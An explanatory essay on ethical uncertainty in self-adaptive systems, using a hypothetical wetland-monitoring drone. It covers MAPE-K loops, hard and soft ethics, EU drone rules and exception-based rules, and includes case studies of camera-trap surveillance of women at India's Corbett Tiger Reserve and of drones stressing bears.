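# Ethical uncertainty in self-adaptive systems: when stakeholders' expectations are unknown, change with context or admit several readings

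## Self-adaptive systems and the choices that law leaves open

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour or configuration while it runs. Engineers build such systems because, when they fix the requirements before deployment (design time), they cannot foresee everything the software will encounter in operation (runtime). A network of battery-powered sensors may transmit at lower power when the signal is strong, and a web service may start more servers when traffic rises. These changes are only of technical interest, but others affect people or animals in ways that the law permits without settling whether they are right. Engineers then need to know what the people concerned expect of the system. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) use the term ethical uncertainty for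 the difficulty that arises when those expectations are partly unobserved, depend on context or can be read in several ways.

Autili and colleagues use an autonomous drone for environmental monitoring as their running example. During a flight, the drone changes its path, choice of sensors and method of collecting data to balance monitoring accuracy, battery consumption, disturbance to wildlife, nearby residents' privacy and regulation. The drone is hypothetical and the figures given for it below are illustrative, since the paper sets out a research agenda and reports no implementation.

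### The adaptation loop

In *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) follows the software engineer Danny Weyns in dividing a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work it was built to do. On the drone, it consists of the motors, flight controller, camera and other sensors, which together collect environmental data. The managing system is a feedback loop that monitors this work and adjusts how the managed system does it, for instance how much energy a survey uses or how sharp its images are.

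Engineers usually build the managing system as a MAPE-K loop, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. The design comes from IBM's work in the early 2000s on computers that would manage themselves, modelled on the human autonomic nervous system. Suppose the drone is surveying a wetland with a village at its edge. In the monitoring step, onboard software reads the battery, position, wind speed and camera images, in which a detector may pick out birds or people. The analysis step compares these readings with the system's goals and works out which other configurations are available, such as a different height, a different route, or a thermal sensor in place of the camera. The planning step selects one and turns it into a sequence of actions, for example climbing forty metres and then switching the camera back on. The execution step passes those actions to the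 flight controller, and monitoring starts again with the drone in its new configuration.

The knowledge in the loop is a repository of models that all four steps share and that the software updates as it runs. On the drone, it would hold a map of restricted airspace, a model of energy use and the drone's goals. The goals matter a good deal for ethics because, if none of them concerns wildlife, the drone will fly on as before even if its camera records a colony of herons taking off in alarm.

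An operator may take part in the loop's decisions, or may only observe and step in when necessary. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes comparable adaptation software for small drones, where the goal is safety and nobody disputes it. The software assesses the drone's stability and surroundings and, if needed, stabilises it so that it can finish its flight, makes it loiter, or lands it on the spot.

### How battery charge drives adaptation

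An ordinary requirement concerns something that the system can measure. Say that the engineers want the drone to land with at least 15 per cent of its charge. The quantity is the charge at landing, which the software predicts from the present charge, the distance home and the wind. The threshold is 15 per cent. The engineers also need an adaptation trigger, the condition that makes the system change its behaviour, and they might set it at 18 per cent, because a new route takes a while to show its effect. (Some researchers, Mahdavi Hezavehi notes, count this delay as a cost of adapting.)

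Halfway through the survey the wind rises and the predicted charge at landing drops to 9 per cent, which fires the trigger. The analysis step finds two alternatives. The drone could skip the farthest stretch of wetland, cover 70 per cent of the remaining area and land with 19 per cent of its charge, or it could turn back at once, cover nothing more and land with 24 per cent. If the engineers want as much coverage as the battery allows, the planning step has a well-defined problem, which is to choose the option *a* with the greatest coverage *C(a)* among those with a landing charge *L(a)* of at least 15 per cent. In that case, the drone skips the farthest stretch.

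Goals in published systems take a similar form. One Internet-of-Things network in Mahdavi Hezavehi's survey of the field must keep packet loss and latency within limits while minimising the energy it uses for communication. An unmanned underwater vehicle must meet a minimum accuracy for its measurements.

Engineers can also make the 15 per cent a runtime requirement, which the system represents explicitly and can check and revise during operation. On a cold day, when batteries deliver less, the software might raise the figure to 20 per cent. People are unlikely to dispute this change, since everybody involved wants the drone to return and anyone can see afterwards whether it did.

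Ethical preferences are harder to fit into this scheme. An ethical preference is a stakeholder's view of what the system should do, or give weight to, where the law leaves a choice. Stakeholders include people who never use the drone but live under its flight path. Autili and colleagues propose treating these preferences as runtime requirements too, but concede that they rest on human judgement and may lack the stable, generally agreed criteria that engineers use to tell whether a system has met a technical requirement. The field also has little experience with them. According to Mahdavi Hezavehi, research on how adaptive systems make decisions has concentrated on the expected benefit of a change, and sometimes its cost, but has largely ignored its risks, in which she includes privacy, environmental, ethical and legal concerns.

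### Hard and soft ethics

In this literature, the idea of a choice that law leaves open comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *Soft ethics, the governance of the digital* (2018), he defines soft ethics as the ethics that applies after compliance with legislation such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. He uses hard ethics to mean the ethics that comes before legislation and helps to shape it. For example, a campaigner who argues that parliament should forbid drones to film private gardens is doing hard ethics, while a company that already complies with the law and asks whether it should film the gardens is doing soft ethics.

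Engineers adopted the distinction between hard and soft ethics but changed the meaning of one of the terms. In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024) locate hard ethics in legal frameworks and established social norms, citing the GDPR as an example, and soft ethics in the moral preferences of individuals and groups. For Autili and colleagues, hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable constraints imposed by law, regulation and safety. They picture these constraints as an envelope around the system's admissible behaviour, with soft ethics covering the choices that remain inside it.

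The engineers thus use a term for the moral argument that goes into making law to mean the law itself. In Floridi's usage, one can condemn a statute on the grounds of hard ethics, but the engineers count the statute as part of hard ethics. Floridi also warns against confusing the regulation of digital technology with its ethics, which he regards as complementary but different. The engineers' usage is still practical because it separates the constraints that the planning step must never trade away from the considerations that it may weigh against one another. Work on self-adaptive systems now generally uses "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" in this sense.

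Boltz and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that helps with triage, the ordering of patients by urgency. The law on triage and patient data belongs to hard ethics, and the system has to comply with it whatever the patient thinks. But a patient may want to give up her place to somebody else, and Boltz and colleagues count that wish as soft ethics, to which the system should be able to respond. They also expect hard ethics to change, for instance when a legislature passes new rules.

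### What drone law settles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets much of the envelope for a monitoring drone in the European Union. The consolidated text of 1 May 2025 requires a drone in the "open" category, where the operator needs no prior authorisation, to stay within 120 metres of the closest point of the earth's surface, with an exception for flying over obstacles. This is a clear hard constraint because height is measurable and the regulation sets the threshold. The planning step can discard every route that breaks the limit before it compares the rest.

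The limit does not apply to every drone in the same way, though. The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene, and the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) does not allow autonomous drones in the open category. EASA (2020) explains that they need a degree of technical verification that this category does not provide. An operator who wants to fly one will normally apply in the "specific" category instead, submit a risk assessment and receive an authorisation from the national authority stating the limits for that operation. Suppose the authorisation for the monitoring drone sets the same 120-metre limit.

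The regulation also covers privacy and wildlife, but less precisely. In the specific category, the operator must have procedures to ensure that flights comply with the GDPR, and must carry out a data protection impact assessment where the national data protection authority requires one. The operator must also draw up guidelines for planning flights so that they minimise nuisance, including noise, to people and animals. The European Commission attaches no number to this duty. Taken literally, it would keep every drone on the ground, so the operator has to minimise nuisance for whatever amount of monitoring is worth doing, and the regulation does not specify that amount. Member states can make part of the decision themselves by prohibiting or restricting flights in particular zones for privacy or environmental reasons, but elsewhere much of it is left to the operator.

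Near the houses at the edge of the wetland, a drone could fly at 50 metres or at 100. With the same lens, it captures four times as many pixels per square metre of ground at the lower height. The extra detail helps a biologist tell one plant from another, but it also makes a resident in her garden easier to recognise. Both heights are under the ceiling, and if the operator has done everything that data protection law and the authorisation require for either flight, the law allows both. The remaining choice is a trade-off between data quality and privacy, which Autili and colleagues place in soft ethics. They hold that no single behaviour in this area is acceptable to everyone, and that several may be ethically defensible, depending on the circumstances and the stakeholder's point of view.

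### Rules with exceptions

One way to build such considerations into software is to write rules that contain their own exceptions. A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule has the form "if condition then obligation, unless exception". Townsend and colleagues introduced the method for deriving these rules from general principles. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine of them for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre and enforced them at runtime.

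One of the nine applies during training sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot gives encouragement. If it has already given encouragement, it shows a question on its screen about how to continue. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. A later exception takes priority over an earlier one.

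A rule of this form for the drone might look as follows. It is an invented illustration and comes from none of the papers.

```
SCOPE Breeding season
RULE D1
IF an occupied nest lies within 80 metres
   THEN climb to 110 metres
UNLESS the survey needs close images of the site
   IN WHICH CASE make one pass at 60 metres
UNLESS birds leave their nests
   IN WHICH CASE leave the site AND alert the operator
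```

The scope line limits the rule to the breeding season. When a nest is near and neither exception applies, the drone climbs. When the survey also needs close images, the drone makes a single pass at 60 metres. If birds also leave their nests, the last exception takes priority and the drone departs. The syntax De Sanctis and colleagues use also allows for delays and deadlines, so the engineers could require the drone to be gone within thirty seconds and specify what it should do if it is not.

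Software can execute a rule like this, and every height in it respects the 120-metre ceiling. But somebody had to choose the figures, and the law would also have allowed a distance of 200 metres instead of 80, or two passes instead of one. The rule also applies equally to a pair of birds that circles for ten seconds and a colony that abandons its eggs, unless its writer has considered the difference and set a threshold between them.

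The engineers could drop the fixed rule and let the planning step weigh the considerations afresh each time. Many adaptive systems already choose by a utility function, a formula that gives every option a score. Mahdavi Hezavehi cites one for a server system that combines response time and cost, each with its own weight. For the drone, the score of an option *a* might be

*U(a)* = *w*₁*Q(a)* − *w*₂*D(a)*,

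where *Q* is data quality and *D* is disturbance, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Say that a flight at 60 metres rates 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for disturbance, and a flight at 110 metres 0.5 and 0.1. The lower flight gains 0.3 in quality and adds 0.3 in disturbance, so it gets the higher score exactly when *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂. Better sensors would improve the estimates of *Q* and *D*. They would do nothing for the weights, which express how much disturbance a sharper picture is worth.

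The engineers could supply the missing number for the battery themselves, and few people would have had reason to object. But the birds' reaction matters to a conservation agency and the pictures matter to the biologists, and the operator may have consulted neither about this stretch of reeds. Meanwhile, the drone is approaching an occupied nest, and flying on, climbing and turning back each have a drawback for someone. What should it do when nobody has specified how much disturbance is acceptable?

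## What ethical uncertainty is and how it differs from other uncertainty

The drone approaching the nest has no figure for how much disturbance is acceptable. The engineers may never have asked the conservation agency for one. They may have asked but received an answer that fits ordinary years and not this year's drought. Or the agency may have told them to "avoid undue disturbance", which the biologists think allows a single low pass, though the agency's own wardens disagree.

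Autili and colleagues propose a definition of ethical uncertainty that covers all of these cases. In their account, the uncertainty arises because engineers can only partly observe stakeholders' ethical expectations at design time, and because those expectations depend on context and surroundings, are plural, and may be open to more than one interpretation.

Autili and colleagues also claim that this uncertainty differs from the "traditional" uncertainty about goals and requirements, which comes from specifications that are incomplete or still evolving. An ethical requirement also has more than one possible interpretation, even after someone has stated it explicitly. An engineer can write "respect the residents' privacy" into the specification, and two reasonable people may still disagree about whether a particular flight complied.

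Their use of the term is not entirely consistent. In the introduction, they also count possible conflicts between preferences as part of ethical uncertainty. Just before the definition, they mention the difficulty of predicting an action's long-term ethical consequences, which the definition leaves out. Whether they have identified anything new depends on what the term covers beyond problems that already have other names.

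### Uncertainty about requirements

Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012), in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, defined uncertainty as incomplete or inconsistent knowledge that prevents a system from determining which of several alternative states is true. In one of their examples, a car's cruise control must switch itself off and alert the driver if it cannot keep a safe distance, but the requirements do not specify whether the lane-keeping module should carry on. The drone's specification would have a similar gap if it required the drone to return home in high wind but did not specify whether the camera should keep recording on the way. Once the engineers notice the gap, they choose one behaviour and add it to the specification.

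The same taxonomy includes ambiguous requirements, whose specification or evaluation criteria people can interpret in different ways. Ramirez and colleagues recommend refining such requirements until the ambiguity is gone, but concede that engineers cannot always do this. Their taxonomy therefore covered multiple interpretations 14 years before Autili and colleagues wrote.

Earlier work on self-adaptive systems also describes expectations that are unobserved or depend on context. Esfahani and Malek, in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, list "uncertainty in the objectives", which arises because users find it hard to express their preferences as mathematical functions and often have conflicting concerns. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) mentions that stakeholders' needs are difficult to identify and that goals can change with new regulations. Cámara, Troya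 and colleagues, in *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe stakeholders who do not know precisely in which contexts to put performance ahead of safety.

For the traditional kind of uncertainty, Autili and colleagues cite *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020), which reports a survey of 51 researchers, mostly about unanticipated change and the models that a system uses at runtime. Respondents recommended probabilities and confidence intervals when a model's parameters are uncertain, and several alternative models when its structure is uncertain. These methods suit quantities such as the battery's drain in a headwind, which has a true value that the software can estimate. They help little with how people interpret a requirement, so the ambiguous requirement that Ramirez and colleagues describe is the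 harder test of whether ethical uncertainty is new.

Some researchers also recognise "belief uncertainty". In *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) collected definitions of uncertainty from 53 researchers. Twenty-five described it as a lack of knowledge, but a few referred to stakeholders interpreting the system or its outputs differently. Cámara and colleagues give the example of two users who trust the same sensor to different degrees because of past experience with it. This resembles a dispute over what privacy requires, except that the users could test the sensor to find out who was right.

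Recent taxonomies that mention ethics tend to treat it as an aspect of some other uncertainty. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar et al., 2026) describes each uncertainty along twelve dimensions, one of which is its ethical implications. For a sensor accurate to within half a millimetre, the entry is "transparency", because engineers ought to disclose the tolerance. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas et al., 2026) classifies uncertainty by where in the system it arises, whether it comes from ignorance or randomness, how severe it is, and when it emerges. The residents' unknown expectations could fit in such a scheme under goals and ignorance, but it is less clear where to put a requirement that everyone has read and that still has no agreed meaning.

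### Facts, moral theories and open conflict

Factual uncertainty concerns what will happen. Suppose everybody agrees that the drone must not drive herons off their eggs, but nobody knows whether a pass at 60 metres would do so. The biologists can find out by watching a few passes and counting the birds that leave. The expectation here is clear and only the birds' behaviour is uncertain, although Autili and colleagues give the actual sensitivity of wildlife as an example of reasoning under ethical uncertainty.

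Moral uncertainty is a decision-maker's uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord represent it as degrees of belief in different moral theories. An operator who knows how the herons will react and what everyone in the village thinks could still be morally uncertain. She might be 70 per cent confident that only the total balance of benefit and harm matters, and 30 per cent confident that nobody may drive an animal from its young for the sake of data. Philosophers have proposed decision rules for acting on such a split. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), Kyle Bogosian argued for building moral uncertainty into machines because moral philosophers disagree so widely. Autili and colleagues cite him in passing, in noting how hard it is to choose a single ethical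 theory for a system to follow.

Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. An operator who is sure that she ought to satisfy as many preferences as possible has no moral uncertainty about the flight, but she may not know what the villagers prefer. If she surveys them all, she will know their preferences but might start to wonder whether satisfying them is the right aim.

Plain conflict between stakeholders involves no uncertainty. If the conservation agency has said in writing that it wants the drone at 110 metres, and the biologists have said in writing that they want it at 60, the operator has a hard choice, but she knows what each party wants. Engineers can look for such conflicts before launch. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a requirements process that models a system's goals explicitly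 and checks them for inconsistencies and value conflicts. Autili and colleagues also treat conflicting values as a separate challenge in the body of their paper, which seems better than including them in the definition of ethical uncertainty.

### If everyone answered every question

A thought experiment helps show what the definition adds. Before the drone's first flight over the wetland, the engineers list every context it could encounter, 200 in all, with three options for the drone in each. Each context is a combination of season, place, weather and activity on the ground. The engineers then ask 40 stakeholders, including everyone the drone could affect, how acceptable each option would be in each context. Everyone answers honestly, and the engineers load all 24,000 answers onto the drone before it takes off.

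The expectations are now observed, but people may later revise them. Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, report from a 2023 seminar that users commonly come to understand their values better through experience and reflection. A resident who has never had a drone above her garden might honestly say in January that she would not mind, and discover in June that she does. To rule this out, the list of contexts has to include "after a month of flights", and she has to foresee her own reaction. These are strong assumptions, but they only show how demanding full observation would be.

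If a drone has a record of what residents expect in each context, their expectations can vary with context without being uncertain. A resident may accept a flight at 50 metres on a winter weekday but object to it during her daughter's wedding. With both answers on file, the drone only has to detect the wedding. If it mistakes the wedding for a market, that is a factual error about what is happening on the ground. In real projects, context adds to ethical uncertainty mainly because it multiplies the questions for stakeholders, and nobody asks them all.

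Plurality is different. Let *p*ᵢ(*a*, *c*) be how acceptable stakeholder *i* finds option *a* in context *c*. The survey supplies every value of *p*. To fly, however, the drone also needs a rule *F* that takes all 40 people's answers for a context and returns one option:

*a* = *F*(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*₄₀; *c*).

The 24,000 answers do not determine *F*, because different rules for combining them can give different heights. One possible rule follows the majority, while another gives a veto to anyone whose home would be in the picture. The engineers could ask the stakeholders which rule they prefer, but if the replies differed, the engineers would need another rule to combine those.

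The answers remove part of the ambiguity by showing what each person means by "respect the residents' privacy". One person means that no face should be recognisable, while her neighbour means that no drone should hover above his hedge, with or without a camera. The answers still leave open which of these meanings the drone should follow.

An operator who knows what every stakeholder thinks can still face a conflict between their preferences, but it is questionable whether this should be called ethical uncertainty. If she is unsure how to resolve the conflict fairly, her doubt is moral uncertainty. The definition requires ethical uncertainty to come from stakeholders' expectations, and a sufficiently good survey would remove any ignorance of those. No operator will ever run that survey, so unobserved and context-dependent expectations remain serious problems for engineers. But Autili and colleagues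 distinguish ethical from traditional uncertainty by its lack of a single interpretation, and this feature is the hardest to classify as uncertainty.

### Is "user-friendly" any different?

A software engineer might object that ethical terms can be made precise in the same way as other ambiguous terms. "User-friendly" is at least as open to interpretation as "respectful of privacy", and engineers have been making it more precise for decades. Weyns and colleagues describe a smart home whose goal is to give its user "high comfort". The engineers refine this into a constant warm temperature, then into what "warm" means in the living room and in the kitchen, and finally into actions such as turning on a heater or opening a window. By the same method, a user-friendly drone could be one that a new operator learns to fly on a survey within an hour, and a drone that is respectful of privacy could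 be one that stays at least 100 metres up near houses and deletes its images after a day. If this works, ethical requirements are ambiguous requirements that are harder to make precise, and they differ from the others only in degree.

Autili and colleagues do not discuss the objection, but they could reply that a customer who orders user-friendly software is entitled to decide what she means by it. The residents did not order the drone and cannot send it back, so nobody can settle the meaning of "privacy" for them as easily. The same is true of a government website that unemployed people must use to claim benefits, where an official's idea of "user-friendly" may shut out somebody with poor eyesight. The reply seems to concern who has the authority to interpret a requirement for other people, and that question can arise with almost any word.

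They could also point out that disputes over ethical terms tend to continue after the refinement. A resident can accept that the drone stayed above 100 metres and still deny that it respected her privacy. Such disputes are probably more common over privacy than over room temperature, but people also complain about software that has passed every usability test, so this too is a difference of degree.

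A better reply is that satisfying users is close to what "user-friendly" means, whereas "right" does not mean satisfying anyone. If people who know a piece of software well find it easy to use, the claim that it is unfriendly to them has little support. But if residents are content for a drone to film their gardens, one can still ask whether the filming is wrong, perhaps because it also shows their children, who had no say.

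This would be a difference in kind, but Autili and colleagues cannot easily give this reply, because they want the system to treat stakeholders' ethical preferences as its requirements. The reply works only if those preferences can be mistaken by some standard beyond themselves. Without such a standard, the difference is one of degree. That may be enough for their purposes, since engineers need different methods for a dispute that ends after one meeting and one that never ends.

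### No answer, or an answer nobody knows

"No single interpretation" can be read in two ways. Either there is no fact of the matter about whether a flight at 50 metres respects the residents' privacy, so there is nothing to be ignorant of, or there is a fact and nobody knows it. Autili and colleagues refer to the absence of a unique interpretation, which suggests the first reading, but they call this "uncertainty", which suggests the second.

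The older definitions assume that there is a fact to be uncertain about. Ramirez and colleagues define uncertainty as the system's inability to tell which of several alternative states is true. Giese, Bencomo and Pasquale, in a chapter on runtime models, describe it as the gap between the information that exists in a running system and the information that is available and measurable. If "respect the residents' privacy" has no correct interpretation, no information is missing, and "indeterminacy" would be a more accurate term than "uncertainty".

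The difference affects how engineers should represent the problem in software. Autili and colleagues ask whether probabilistic, fuzzy or evidential methods are best for ethical reasoning, and the answer depends partly on which reading is correct. A probability of 0.6 that the flight respects privacy makes sense if there is a hidden fact, because further evidence could move the number towards 0 or 1. A fuzzy value of 0.6 would mean that the flight respects privacy to a fair extent, and it could stay at 0.6 however much anyone learned. Neither number is suitable when one resident thinks the flight is fine and another thinks it is an outrage. Averaging their views to 0.5 would represent a moderate opinion that neither resident holds.

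It may also be a definite fact that heights of 50 and 100 metres are equally permissible. In that case, the drone makes no mistake by choosing either, and there is uncertainty only if somebody doubts that they are equally permissible.

How one judges the claim also depends on one's view of ethics. A moral realist thinks that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anybody believes. She would agree that people interpret "respect privacy" in many ways but deny that this shows how many of the interpretations are right, just as disagreement about the cause of a disease does not show that it has several causes. The variation in expectations between individuals, groups and cultures that Autili and colleagues cite is evidence of disagreement. A realist can also accept that the right height varies with context, because a height that harms a nesting bird may be harmless when the nest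 is empty.

A relativist holds that moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a person or community. The flight at 50 metres may be wrong in a village where people expect to be left alone and fine in the next village, where half the residents own drones. For the relativist, no single interpretation is correct in both villages, but one can be correct within each, and an operator from elsewhere may well get it wrong. Relativism is harder to apply when a single flight passes over both villages, because their standards differ.

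A value pluralist thinks there are several basic values, such as privacy, knowledge and the welfare of animals, that do not all reduce to one. She need not be a relativist. Isaiah Berlin, perhaps the best-known pluralist, insisted that the values were objective. A pluralist might say that the meaning of "privacy" is clear enough but that we lack a scale for comparing a loss of privacy with a gain in knowledge. Someone who owned both the drone and the wetland, with no other stakeholders to disagree with, would face the same difficulty. Autili and colleagues touch on this when they describe conflicts between values as often incommensurable and note that a single stakeholder may care about several values, each up to some threshold. But the "plurality" in their definition refers to stakeholders' expectations, and values would still conflict even if all the stakeholders agreed.

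Engineers can build a drone without settling which of these views is correct, but they need to know whether more information could resolve a disagreement. If they wrongly assume it could, they will keep collecting feedback in the hope of finding an answer, and meanwhile some default setting will determine what the drone does.

### What people prefer and what is right

Suppose instead that all 40 stakeholders want the sharpest pictures possible and do not mind if the drone drives the herons off their nests twice a week, and that no law protects this colony. The engineers have observed every expectation, the answers do not vary with context, and everybody means the same thing by them. There is then no ethical uncertainty by the definition, and the drone can fly low with confidence, but it may still be wrong to treat the herons this way.

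The objection is that people's preferences do not settle what is right. In this example, the birds suffer most of the harm, and nobody could ask them what they prefer. Autili and colleagues want the drone to weigh disturbance to wildlife, but their definition refers to stakeholders' ethical expectations, and herons have no such expectations. Somebody has to speak for the herons, so the software receives that person's view of what herons are owed.

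One answer is that ethical preferences are more than tastes, because stakeholders can usually give reasons for them. If 40 people think carefully about the herons and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is correct. The evidence is weaker here because all 40 benefit from that conclusion.

Preferences can also do more than provide evidence. If a resident freely agrees to let the drone film her garden, her agreement may be what makes the filming acceptable, and the same flight would have wronged her if she had refused. Her opinion about how much noise the herons should tolerate cannot make disturbing them acceptable in the same way, because she cannot consent on their behalf. Both would count as ethical preferences in this literature, but an engineer who gives them the same weight would be treating her permission and her opinion as the same kind of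 input.

Autili and colleagues want the outcomes of conflicts to be "ethically defensible and socially legitimate", not just accepted. The definition does not explain what makes an outcome defensible, nor should we expect it to. It helps engineers find out why they do not know what stakeholders expect, and so whether to ask more people, ask about more situations or prepare for several readings of the same answer. It cannot establish whose expectations ought to count, or whether those people are right.

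## Preferences that designers cannot observe

Nobody can decide whose expectations of a drone should count without first finding out what those expectations are. Autili and colleagues name the limited observability of expectations at design time as the first source of ethical uncertainty. Designers may miss a preference because they never asked the person who holds it, or because that person formed it only when a drone flew overhead. What people tell designers may also differ from what they do, and affected animals, such as herons, cannot tell designers anything.

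### People nobody asked

One documented case is the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, where the forest authorities use drones and camera traps (cameras triggered by motion). Between October 2018 and December 2019, the social scientist Trishant Simlai interviewed 270 people who live around the reserve. The University of Cambridge has summarised the resulting study, *The Gendered Forest* (2024), which also involved the conservation researcher Chris Sandbrook.

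Women from the villages go into the forest every day for firewood and herbs, and many stay for hours to get away from difficult homes. They sing as they work, partly to keep elephants and tigers away. When they notice a camera trap, they sing and talk more quietly because they do not know who might be watching or listening. This makes them more likely to surprise a dangerous animal. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed, although the university does not claim that a camera contributed to her death.

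Engineers specifying a wildlife camera would consider battery life, trigger speed and rain, but few would ask whether it might stop anyone singing. Simlai says nobody could have realised that cameras for monitoring mammals would harm the women's mental health, and he is probably right about the singing. But it was already known that wildlife cameras photograph people. *Human Bycatch* (Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams, 2018) surveyed 235 researchers who had used camera traps in 65 countries. The cameras had photographed people in 90.1 per cent of their latest projects, although 91.9 per cent of the projects had not set out to do so. About a third of the researchers had pictures of people doing something private, and only 26.6 per cent had a procedure in advance for handling pictures of people. Of the 59.2 per cent who had told local residents about the project, only 12.3 per cent said they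 had asked for permission.

Operators who do ask may ask the wrong people. In The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*, Simlai alleges that Corbett's drone team sought the headman's permission before flying over villages dominated by upper castes or landowners, but flew over all-Dalit villages without asking anyone. (Dalits, formerly called untouchables, are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy.) Even a headman's permission would have been poor evidence of what the women thought, because some of the men, according to the study, encouraged the surveillance to stop women from "straying".

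The study also accuses rangers of flying drones over women to frighten them out of the forest. Saket Badola, the reserve's field director, told The Independent that the allegations were "absurd" and that the drones were there to manage wildlife. Whether or not the accusation is true, deliberate intimidation is not a case of ethical uncertainty, because the women would clearly object to it. The singing is more relevant to engineers, because even a well-meaning operator could cause the women to stop.

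### Views that form on contact

The authorities might not have learned much even if they had consulted the women before putting up the first camera. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai says that the women had always been scared of the cameras but had never thought of them as a question of consent or privacy. Even women who were afraid could have left a questionnaire about "privacy concerns" blank.

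Psychologists call many preferences constructed, meaning that people work out what they prefer when they face a choice instead of recalling an answer they already have. The result can depend on the wording of the question and on what comes to mind. When engineers ask a villager about "environmental monitoring", she may think of clean water and say yes. She may answer differently, and just as sincerely, if they ask about "a camera above your garden" and she thinks of her garden.

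Engineers can give residents some of the experience they lack through a demonstration flight, so that they hear the motors and see the pictures before they answer. It is harder to help someone who has the reaction but not the concept. Open questions about what people do in a place, and when they would rather be alone there, would probably have revealed more about the singing than any question about privacy. But to answer honestly, the women might have had to reveal what they went into the forest to keep to themselves, such as the smoking, drinking and talk about their fathers-in-law that Simlai mentions.

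Asking people for their views can also help to create those views. After Simlai published his research, a union of women from the villages invited him to give a talk, and he reports that the community stood by the questions he had raised. The women's fear and quieter singing suggest that he did not bring the objection with him, because by his account they were already afraid and he mainly added the vocabulary of consent. With a milder reaction, such as faint unease about a drone on the horizon, it might be impossible to tell whether an interviewer had discovered a preference or produced it.

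### Words and actions

Designers who distrust what people say they want may prefer to watch what they do. Among the researchers whom Sandbrook and colleagues surveyed, 2.7 per cent had received an official complaint about their cameras and 8.4 per cent a verbal one, but 76.1 per cent said that somebody had interfered with at least one camera. People removed, covered and shot at cameras, and someone lit a fire against a tree to burn the camera on it. An operator's estimate of how many people object to the cameras would therefore depend on which behaviour the operator counted, ranging from almost nobody for official complaints to almost everybody for interference.

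Damage to a camera does not show whether someone objected to being photographed or wanted to steal the camera. When the researchers guessed at people's motives, 66.5 per cent mentioned fear or concern about what might happen to the images, and 53.9 per cent mentioned a wish to sell or reuse the camera. Projects in which people appeared in more than 1 per cent of the pictures were more likely to suffer damage. This fits an objection to being photographed, but it fits theft equally well, because more potential thieves pass a camera on a busy path. Covered lenses are better evidence of an objection, because a thief gains nothing by covering a lens. Somebody had blocked or covered a camera in 23.4 per cent of the projects.

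The Inquirer's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) reports that villagers near Corbett destroyed camera traps after local men shared a picture of an autistic woman relieving herself in the forest. A doctoral researcher at Corbett writes in Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *Negotiating The Gaze* that wildlife researchers often dismiss such acts as attempts to erase evidence of a crime. A log entry such as "camera 14 offline" does not show whether the cause was outrage, poaching or a flat battery.

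Economists infer people's preferences from their choices and call these revealed preferences. The method works best when people have alternatives. A woman who walks past a camera because she needs firewood reveals little about whether she accepts the camera. The Independent reports that some women at Corbett went deeper into the forest to avoid surveillance. The cameras would then have taken fewer pictures of them, and software that measured intrusion by the number of pictures would have recorded a decrease.

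People adjust their answers to please an official or stay out of trouble, so designers should not always believe words over actions. But a person can also hold an ethical preference and act against it. Someone who favours higher taxes, for example, may still claim every deduction.

### Bears that stay where they are

Animals cannot state a preference, so designers who want to avoid distressing them have to rely on their reactions, which may not be visible. Mark Ditmer of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues flew a small quadcopter 20 metres above four wild black bears 18 times, in an experiment reported in 2015 in *Current Biology* and described in Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear*. Each bear had a GPS collar and a heart monitor. Heart rates rose sharply, in one case from 41 beats a minute to 162, and returned to normal within about half an hour. But the bears seldom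 moved away. The Register's *Riddle solved* (2015) mentions only two cases of a bear running off, and quotes Ditmer as saying that without the monitors his team would have concluded that bears respond only occasionally.

The bear with a heart rate of 162 beats per minute travelled nearly 7 kilometres over the next 28 hours, into a neighbouring female's territory. A drone that filmed her for a minute would have shown only that she was standing in a field.

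Staff of the wildlife refuge on Kodiak Island, Alaska, have counted brown bears at salmon streams from small crewed aircraft since 1982, flying at about 120 to 150 metres. In *Aerial surveys cause large but ephemeral decreases in bear presence*, Deacy, Leacock and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the flights drove the bears away. Observers on hilltops above one stream scanned it every 15 or 30 minutes and saw 62 per cent of the bears leave when an aircraft came over. On days without flights, the count over the same hours fell by only 4 per cent. The bears were back within three hours of a flight.

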